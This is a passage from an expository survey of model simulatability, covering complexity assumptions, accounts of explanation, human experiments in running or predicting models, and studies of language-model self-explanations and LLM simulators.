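The small perceptron helps to explain why. Fixing more features never breaks a full guarantee, so it is safe to remove features one at a time, but a probabilistic guarantee may break when more features are fixed. The perceptron answers "yes" for the input (1, 1, 1). If all eight inputs are equally likely and no feature is fixed, the chance of a "yes" is 62.5 percent (5 in 8). Fixing the second feature at 1 lowers it to 50 percent, because that feature counts against a "yes".

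### What the results assume

Nobody has proved that the complexity classes in these tables differ. If P equalled NP, every NP-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time and most of the differences would vanish, but most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. The difference between decision diagrams and networks on the smallest guarantee depends on the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ.

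In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A computer has checked the proof, and Anthropic (October 2026) published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, requires exponential time. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so refuting it doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps for n variables would violate the hypothesis. It would need only about a million steps for 400 variables, but its running time would eventually outgrow any fixed power of n.

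The main results of Barceló and colleagues don't depend on the hypothesis, and the problems in their table remain complete for the same classes without it. But without it, NP-completeness is no longer a reason to expect that a problem takes exponential time. Better methods for 3-SAT might also speed up explanations of networks, if translating the questions into 3-SAT doesn't enlarge them too much.

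The comparison of 6 layers with 36 rests on the separate assumption that each level of the series contains harder problems than the one below. The refutation doesn't overturn this assumption, but it removes a standard argument for a similar one, that the clique problem stays hard when k is small. Researchers used to infer this from the hypothesis.

All these results also concern the worst case. Marques-Silva warns against assuming that a problem that is hard in the worst case must be hard in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning and scheduling problems, can take exponential time but hardly ever does. Finding explanations for random forests and rule lists is also hard in theory, but general-purpose logic solvers can do it efficiently. Medium and large neural networks have been much harder to explain, though recent methods make progress by guaranteeing an explanation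 only for inputs close to the original.

### Explanation and understanding

Barceló and colleagues hold that some models are harder to explain than others. But in *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that complexity only makes the explanation of a neural network harder to understand, and never makes the network less explainable.

They start from philosophers' general accounts of scientific explanation. In the best-known account, to explain an event is to deduce it from facts and at least one law. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that magnets attract iron-based metals and that someone brought a magnet close. A more detailed explanation might add friction, distances and the laws of motion. It would be harder to follow but still an explanation, because the deduction would still be valid. They make similar arguments for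 three other accounts, based on statistics, causes and mechanisms.

The main example Erasmus and colleagues use is an 18-layer network that rates breast density in mammograms. To explain one of its ratings, a person could list the image's pixel values, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The rating can be deduced from these. Few people would learn much from such a list, but Erasmus and colleagues count it as an explanation.

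By this standard, a person who simulates a model carries out the deduction, so they have a complete explanation of the prediction. They may still not understand it. Erasmus and colleagues hold that understanding requires something in addition to an explanation, which most philosophers describe as a relation between the person and the explanation, such as grasping it. They consider it a normal part of learning that a student can repeat a correct explanation before understanding it.

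The theory also applies to the smoke alarm. Erasmus and colleagues discuss an old philosophical example in which an explanation of why salt dissolved includes the irrelevant premise that it was under a spell. The premise makes the explanation worse, but the deduction is still valid. Similarly, the nine irrelevant sensors make the tree's path a poor explanation but not a false one. Removing them is what Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation, which means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

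Some philosophers reject the separation of explanation from understanding. On pragmatic accounts, something counts as an explanation only if it suits its audience, so a list of millions of weights explains nothing to a doctor. Erasmus and colleagues reply that keeping the two apart makes it clearer what people lack when they complain about black boxes. They admit that, on their view, many bad explanations still count as explanations.

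The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides agree that the doctor doesn't understand the network. Distinguishing between running a model and understanding it is still useful for judging what simulation achieves. A patient who received the full list of weights, and had years to work through them, could confirm that the network produces the rating they were given, but would have to start a new search to learn what would have changed it.

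## Experiments in which people ran models by hand

An operation count measures how much work a model takes to run, but not how often people run it correctly. To test that, researchers have given people a complete model and asked for its output. In the experiment closest to Lipton's test, Slack and colleagues had people do the arithmetic on a worksheet. In most of the other experiments, people saw the whole model but could answer without calculating.

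### Calculating on a worksheet

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through the survey platform Prolific and paid each of them $3.50. Every participant ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order and on different data. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a basic addition problem and said they had fully tried to get the answers right.

The datasets were synthetic and had two, three or five features with names like a, b and c, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. They were simple enough for all three kinds of model to reach 100 percent accuracy. The researchers had planned a dataset with ten features but dropped it because people in the pilot studies took too long.

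Participants saw the decision tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they used a worksheet with one line per feature. They multiplied each value by its printed weight, added the results and the constant, and applied the sigmoid function to the total. The answer was "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The network's worksheet repeated this layout for every hidden unit, with one page per layer, and described the ReLU as taking the larger of zero and the total, so participants didn't need to know what a neural network is.

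One network worksheet in the paper has the inputs a = −85 and b = −17. On the first page, the participant works out

f = max(0, −2.42a + 0b + 0.84) = 206.54

g = max(0, −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58) = 16.42

h = max(0, 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31) = 0

and on the second page

j = max(0, 0f + 0g + 0h − 0.83) = 0

k = max(0, −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09) = 0

l = max(0, −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73) = 0

The last page combines these into z = 0j + 2k + 0.57l − 4.78 = −4.78. A negative z means a probability below 0.5, so the answer is "no".

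This network has two hidden layers of three units each, but the paper's text describes a single hidden layer of three. With five inputs, a network with one such layer would take 39 operations and a network with two would take 60, so it is unclear how many operations the networks required.

After running each model, participants judged a second input that differed slightly from the first. They could see their earlier numbers but had no blanks for a new calculation.

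| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time. On the original input, participants did better than that with all three models, and Slack and colleagues count this as strong support for the claim that all three, including the network, are simulatable.

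Doing better than chance is a low standard, though. If everyone who couldn't run a model guessed, about 54 percent of participants could run the tree, 27 percent the logistic regression and 20 percent the network. This estimate is rough, because someone who gets one multiplication wrong may still get a result on the correct side of 0.5. But it suggests that even with a worksheet, most participants couldn't reliably run a linear model with at most five features.

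Participants did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models. The gap of 36 people between logistic regression and the network was not significant. To guard against chance findings, the researchers multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they considered. Without that correction, the p-value for this gap would have been about 0.05, so the result doesn't show whether the two models are equally easy to run.

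### How size affects time and accuracy

Slack and colleagues' participants took longer when a model needed more operations. Their accuracy clearly fell as the operation count rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because their counts varied less or because some participants hadn't understood the task.

Some participants needed more than 30 minutes to run a neural network by hand. If the network required 100 operations, each took more than 18 seconds on average, over three times the five seconds that the earlier estimates assumed. The researchers suspect that these participants kept going because they feared losing their pay, and that someone with a real task might give up. They conclude that neural networks are not simulatable when time is short.

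Participants consistently failed to get both answers right for the largest networks, so the researchers tentatively suggested that people struggle with models of more than 100 operations. But the experiment included no trees or linear models of that size, partly because they might not have fitted on the screen. The difficulty could therefore come from the number of operations or from something else about networks.

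Researchers can separate the effects of a model's size and type by varying the size of a single type of model. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* with decision sets, which are collections of rules in which the reader looks for the one that applies. The rules, which they wrote by hand, recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't use their knowledge of human diets or diseases. A rule might list the foods an alien would accept when it was "rainy and grumpy or calm".

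The researchers recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept 367 after excluding anyone who failed the practice questions and six people who spent over five minutes on a single question. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing an observation would alter the verdict.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
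|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

These are averages over people who answered correctly. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. In an invented example, the rules might define "unsettled" as "rainy or windy" and then use the new word. People remember more when they can group things into familiar chunks, but these names were new to the participants, who had to look up each definition before they could use it. Lage and colleagues hadn't expected the result and suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan.

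Adding new concepts and naming them each had a significant effect for both medicines and meals, while repetition had no significant effect for either. The length of the rules had a significant effect in only one setting, which was meals according to the paper's text but medicines according to its table of results.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and believe people coped with harder rules by taking longer. When the researchers imposed time limits in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower. The exclusions probably helped too, since everyone who remained had shown they could do the task.

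Other researchers have found different effects of model size. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models. It also describes one by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people considered larger models more understandable. The second study measured how understandable the models seemed, which may differ from how well people can use them.

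People take longer to use more complex models even when their accuracy doesn't change, so some researchers compare models by how long people need. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates made predictions with several kinds of rule model for credit-card data. They took less than half as long with the paper's own compact rules as with two older methods. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) makes human speed part of the training objective, so each model's score depends on how quickly people can predict the label it gives to a case.

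Such studies are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic proxies for simulatability instead of human participants. It compares models that choose actions, as in a game, and finds that no type offers the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task.

### Judging a changed input

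On the changed input, people who had just worked through a neural network did little better than chance. Their 499 correct answers would be significantly above half in a single test (p of about 0.03), but not after correcting for 28 tests. People did significantly better with logistic regression than with neural networks.

In the worksheet above, the change moved a from −85 to −89. A person can see without redoing the arithmetic that the answer has to stay "no". Only k and l can raise z, and before the ReLU their totals were −221 and −85. The change in a moves these totals by about 11 and 4, so both remain far below zero. But noticing this requires thinking about how the layers fit together, and the worksheet only listed what to multiply and add.

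Participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original, which suggests that they didn't run the whole model again. Anyone who reran it correctly would have got the right answer, so the results measure quick judgement about the model more than the ability to simulate it.

Lage and colleagues found a similar difficulty with rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to predict a recommendation, depending on the experiment. In the experiments on rule length, the odds of a correct answer were also about 80 percent lower, even though the question required only a yes or no. The researchers think people first ran the rules on the original case and then had to do further work.

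### Estimating without calculating

Many people who see a model's formula glance at it and estimate the result. Researchers call any prediction of a model's output forward simulation, whether people calculate it or only estimate it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on New York City apartment prices with 3,800 people. In the first two, the researchers asked participants to estimate a model's output.

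All participants saw the same apartments with the same eight features, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. A linear model predicted each price. For some people the model used two features and for others all eight. Some saw its weights, while for others the model was hidden and they saw only its predictions. The first experiment also had a group with no model:

| Group | Participants |
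|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | 248 |
| Eight features, weights visible | 247 |
| Two features, weights hidden | 247 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | 256 |
| No model | 252 |

The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The eight-feature model used the same three numbers and added six more terms, which lowered the prediction to $957,560. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and chose typical apartments for which the two rounded predictions matched, as they do here at $1 million. Because both groups saw the same predictions, any difference between them came from how the model looked.

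Participants first studied ten apartments with their predicted and actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then used a slider to guess the model's prediction, saw that prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions significantly better than the other groups. The group that could see all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who couldn't see the model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same pattern.

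Calculating the eight-feature model by hand takes 16 operations, or about 80 seconds at five seconds each, so it easily passes Lipton's test for most purposes. People could have ignored six of the terms and got almost the same answer. The result shows that people may fail to anticipate the output of a linear model they could easily calculate, and that seeing its weights may hinder them. Nobody asked them to calculate the output, so the result doesn't show that they were unable to.

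In *Rules or Weights?* (March 2026), Rawshan, Wang and Lim trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features, then approximated each network with a linear model and a decision tree. They asked 24 students to think aloud while using these simpler models to predict the network's answer. With the linear model, some students multiplied only the terms that looked important and roughly estimated the total. Others skipped the multiplication and considered only whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the feature's value was high or low. One student found it hard to decide when the total was near zero because "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". With the tree, students did run the model, comparing each value with its threshold and following the branches.

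In the main experiment, 340 people made predictions with the linear model, the tree or a mixture of both. For the mushrooms, people who had the tree matched the network 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for people who had the linear model's weights. Someone who ran the simple models perfectly would have scored 90 percent, because the models agreed with the network on only 90 percent of the cases.

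But people did better with the weights than with the tree on two tasks involving wines. When they predicted the wines from memory, those who had learned the weights scored 72.3 percent and those who had learned the tree scored 63.9 percent. When they had to change one feature of a wine to flip the network's answer, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with the weights and 26.8 percent with the tree. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference between the wine and mushroom results partly to the data, because the mushrooms' features had more curved relationships with the outcome. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Using three weights instead of six, or a tree with two levels instead of three, made no significant difference.

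### Visible models and bad advice

People often want a transparent model because they expect to know when to follow it and when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this expectation by comparing participants' own price estimates with the model's predictions.

On typical apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. People who saw the simple two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, even though in the first experiment they reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

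The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it predicted about $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the weights could have noticed the cause, but their estimates stayed closer to the bad prediction than those of people with a hidden model. The second experiment confirmed this. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with visible and hidden models did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction.

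In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model and could revise their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000, they have given the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, seeing the model's coefficients also didn't make participants do worse on the unusual apartments.

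Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw two possible reasons why the harm had disappeared. In the earlier experiments, a display full of numbers might have kept people from noticing the strange layout, but in this one they looked at each apartment before the numbers appeared. People might also have stuck too closely to the last figure they wrote down, which was their own first estimate in this experiment but their guess of the model's prediction in the earlier ones. People who could see the simple model had guessed its inflated price quite well.

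The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less than people who couldn't. With the warning, the two groups didn't differ significantly, and people departed further from the bad predictions overall.

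This supports the explanation that the extra information distracted people. It doesn't rule out that seeing the formula made people trust the model more and that the warning counteracted this. For the most extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small gap between visible and hidden models may have remained despite the warning (p = 0.10).

The researchers suggest hiding a model's weights until a user asks for them, rather than keeping them secret. They point out that they could design the misleading apartments only because they had read the weights and seen how much the model added to the predicted price for a bathroom. Reading the weights carefully beforehand helped them find the model's mistake, although seeing the weights during each decision did not help the participants.

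### Linear models against networks

Slack and colleagues' experiment is the only one of these in which people ran both linear models and neural networks. Its results fit the common view that linear models are easier to run, but mainly on the changed input. On the original input, which is closest to Lipton's test, the difference was small and uncertain.

Size may explain any difference between the networks and the logistic regressions, because every network took more operations to run than every logistic regression. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would give people a linear model and a network that take about the same number of operations. Lipton's argument implies that the linear model would have no automatic advantage in that test.

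The layout also matters because the worksheets divided both models into lines of multiplication and addition, which may have hidden the difficulty of organizing a network's calculation without them. The tree came as a diagram and required only comparisons, so its better results may reflect the diagram, the easier operations or both. Slack and colleagues limit their conclusions to the layouts, data and inputs they used.

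The results also depend on which participants are included. Slack and colleagues dropped 7 percent of their participants, while Lage and colleagues dropped 59 percent, mostly for failing the practice questions. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, almost as many as they kept. Stricter selection raises accuracy without changing the model. A lawyer with a spreadsheet, an afternoon to work and a client's freedom at stake might succeed where a hurried online worker fails. Lipton asks whether a person *can* do the calculation, and the average performance of paid volunteers may underestimate that ability.

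Anonymous features are useful here because they separate the ability to run a model from the ability to interpret its parts. But they also remove the knowledge that a doctor or loan officer would use to spot an absurd result. All of Slack and colleagues' models were perfectly accurate on the synthetic data, so nobody would have had a reason to choose the network.

Recent studies have mostly tested models that researchers already expected to be readable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) had 25 people, from novices to experts, answer questions from the plots of an additive model, and they got 83.2 percent of the warm-up questions right. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a neural network playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose in four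 situations. The researchers picked this tree partly because it had the clearest rules, and they acknowledge that testing one model in one game limits their conclusions. The tree branches on numbers that another network extracted from the screen, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so a person can follow it without knowing what is happening in the game.

No experiment is needed to show that people can't run large models, such as the language model Kimi K2.6, by hand. Experiments are useful for models that take a person between a few minutes and a few hours to run, where skill, layout and patience decide whether people succeed. So far, researchers have tested only the lower end of that range.

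## Predicting a model's output from an explanation

Nobody can run a large neural network by hand, but people may still be able to predict what it will do. A doctor who has heard that an image classifier reacts to dark, irregular edges might guess correctly which moles it will flag. Many researchers call this ability simulatability too, so the word now has two meanings. In Lipton's sense, a person works through the calculation using the parameters, while in the newer sense, a person predicts the output from an explanation, usually without calculating anything.

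### How the second meaning arose

The newer meaning dates from about the same time as Lipton's. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed helping people build better mental models by explaining complex data with typical examples plus "criticism", examples that the typical ones fail to represent. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their criterion for an interpretable method as whether a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". "Efficiently" resembles Lipton's "reasonable time", but the criterion doesn't mention the calculations.

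A year later, Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez made prediction an experimental task in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The explanation can be the model itself or a post-hoc explanation of a black box, so the task covers both meanings of simulatability. Someone who calculates the output from the whole model also passes Lipton's test, while someone given only a summary has to predict the output without seeing the calculations.

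Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite Lipton but define a model as simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". This definition leaves out the parameters and calculations. They also changed counterfactual simulation, a second task from the 2017 paper. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to ask people how an input would have to change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and asked people what the model would now predict, which is easier to do with many cases.

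### Passing one test and failing the other

Nobody could run Nanda and colleagues' network for addition with remainders by hand in reasonable time, but anyone who knows its task can predict almost every output in seconds. By contrast, a person with a calculator can apply the rule "replace x with 3.9 × x × (1 − x)" 40 times, but no short description lets them predict the result without doing the calculation.

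| Model | Running it by hand | Predicting its output from a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network for addition with remainders | fails | passes |
| Rule repeated 40 times | passes | fails |

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, since they determine every output, but people can hardly predict anything by looking at them.

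Like Lipton's definition, forward simulation requires people to demonstrate an ability, not just say that a model seems clear, but it doesn't require them to follow the mechanism. Someone can correctly predict the addition network's answers without knowing anything about its rotations and frequencies. In Lipton's terms, the test usually measures how useful a post-hoc explanation is, not how transparent the model is.

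The result also depends on the explanation and the inputs, so the same black box can score well with one explanation or set of inputs and badly with another. This makes the test useful for comparing explanations, but anyone who calls a model simulatable in this sense must say which explanation and inputs they used. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study with human participants, uses forward simulation as its main measure but treats prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

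### Whether explanations help people predict

People can do well on a forward simulation test without learning anything from the explanations. LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, fits a small linear model around one case and also displays the predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation can read the answer there. And if a model is usually right, people can predict its output by solving the problem themselves.

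Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to prevent both. They explained some cases and tested people on others, and they chose the test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their neural networks predicted whether an excerpt from a film review was positive and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

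In the forward test, the students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Any average improvement should therefore come from the explanations, apart from the effect of seeing the cases twice.

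Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output about 63 percent of the time on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, but there was no other clear improvement. The p-values were 0.014 and 0.032, out of 20 comparisons, so neither result would remain significant after the kind of correction that Slack and colleagues applied. The margins of error were wide, so some of the other methods may also help.

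An explanation can leave out information needed to predict a model's output. For example, a method called Anchor explained a positive prediction by the single word "bittersweet". When "teary" replaced that word in the review, the explanation no longer applied, and students couldn't tell from it that the prediction would change to negative.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. This supports Lipton's warning about tuning explanations to satisfy users.

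### A formal definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, give the predictive meaning a mathematical form, which they call inference equivariance. Let m be the model and h the user's mental model, meaning the rule the user applies in their head. Let τ be a translation from the model's variables into terms the user knows. Leaving out probabilities, the condition is

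h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x

On the left, the user translates the input and applies their own rule. On the right, the model runs and the user translates its output. The two results must be the same.

The 2025 paper gives an example with two features, in which a model classifies pictures of the digits 0 and 1. The first feature translates as "is a one", the second as "is red", and an output of 1 as "even".

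| Is a one (x₁) | Is red (x₂) | Model's output | Translated output | User's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | even | even |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | even | even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | odd | odd |

For the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user translates the input as "not a one and not red", concludes that the digit is a zero, and also answers "even". If the translation were bad, for example if both values of x₁ translated as "is a one", the user would call every digit odd and would not match the model's answer for this input.

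Barbiero and colleagues give two cautions. The first is that checking every input is intractable. Even this small table has no row for a red 1, and if the model labeled it even, the condition would fail despite three successful checks. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues are wrong, however, to say that this number exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.

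They suggest reducing the input to the information that affects the output. If colour never matters in the example, two checks are enough. But finding out whether a feature ever matters can be hard too. Bassan and colleagues proved this even for linear models with a yes/no output.

The second caution is that being able to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. Models that work differently can give the same outputs, as the two small networks for the medical tests do, so a person may predict every answer without knowing how the model reaches it.

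Barbiero and colleagues therefore add three requirements. The model must keep only the information relevant to the task, its variables must mean the same things as the user's, and it must have a structure the user can reason about. For example, if the user can reason only in linear terms, the model must be linear. The requirement about structure restores some of Lipton's concern with how the model works. They offer all four conditions as a hypothesis about what interpretability requires.

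### Language models explaining their own answers

Language models can explain their own answers in free-form text. Chen and colleagues were the first to test whether these explanations help people predict a model's answers to related questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

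In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and gave correct background, but it misled readers about how the model would answer a related question.

Chen and colleagues measured precision and generality. Precision is how often the person's prediction matches the model's answer on related questions, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is how varied those questions are. On yes/no questions that require some factual reasoning, precision averaged about 80 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It made no clear difference whether a model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards.

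People also judged how plausible the explanations were, and plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the models more predictable. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the 80 percent doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

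*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made that comparison. Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The students saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and had to guess GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Language models wrote some of the altered questions, and Hong and Roth produced the others by making a specific kind of change, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds".

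| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Context added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| **All** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

Each kind of question had 100 trials, so the overall gain is only about 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could plausibly be due to chance. The explanations raised the students' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their improvement at predicting GPT-4 justified.

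The students' comments suggest why the gain was small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion the students could apply to the altered question. When the altered question was nearly the same as the original, students could guess correctly without an explanation by assuming the answer would stay the same. Some explanations misled students. One student switched from a correct guess to a wrong one because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that it would call police work dangerous.

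Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, and the explanations seemed to help them far more than they helped the students. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students always had to choose.

In one typical setting, the weaker judge's overall accuracy rose from 48 to 81 percent, but the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 57 to 91 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 percent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69 to 85 percent, half the reported gain. The model judge's predictions matched the students' on only about 60 percent of the questions the students answered.

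The kind of explanation may also matter. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares explanations that models write freely with verbal descriptions of which parts of the input mattered. According to a review in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), step-by-step reasoning made the model's answers much easier to predict than these descriptions did.

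### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers have also looked for automatic substitutes for the people in these experiments. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to make the predictions and compared their results with those of people, including Hase and Bansal's students. More recent studies use language models. Forward simulation had kept the part of Lipton's definition that requires a person, and these substitutes drop it.

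In September 2026, Poché and colleagues reported that language models used to predict another model's output can score well while largely bypassing the explanations they are given. In their tests, a language model, the simulator, predicts how another model will classify short texts. In one task, the classifier decides whether a biography describes a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The simulator may see 20 examples with the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. The classifier gets half of the selected texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score about 50 percent.

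Given a task description and the names of the classes, but no examples or explanations, the simulators scored above 70 percent on several datasets. To reach 70 percent, a simulator must reproduce at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. The simulators presumably did this because the same texts mislead both models. Choosing cases that the classifier gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

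Adding explanations brought small gains for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. The content of the explanations sometimes made little difference. For the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another showed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the dentist class. Both methods had an average score of 71.2 percent. Explanations helped most on harder tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance, where the simulators had lower scores without explanations.

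Replacing the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1 stops the simulator from naming the right class from the text alone, but Poché and colleagues found that it creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, so that the simulator learns, for example, that Class_0 means "surgeon". This explanation beat every real explanation method they tested, although it contains no information about how the classifier makes its decisions.

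Poché and colleagues recommend including such a useless explanation as a baseline, testing several simulators, and using more cases that the classifier gets wrong. They also recommend new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows. They don't claim that simulators ignore explanations entirely. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at the classification task without them.
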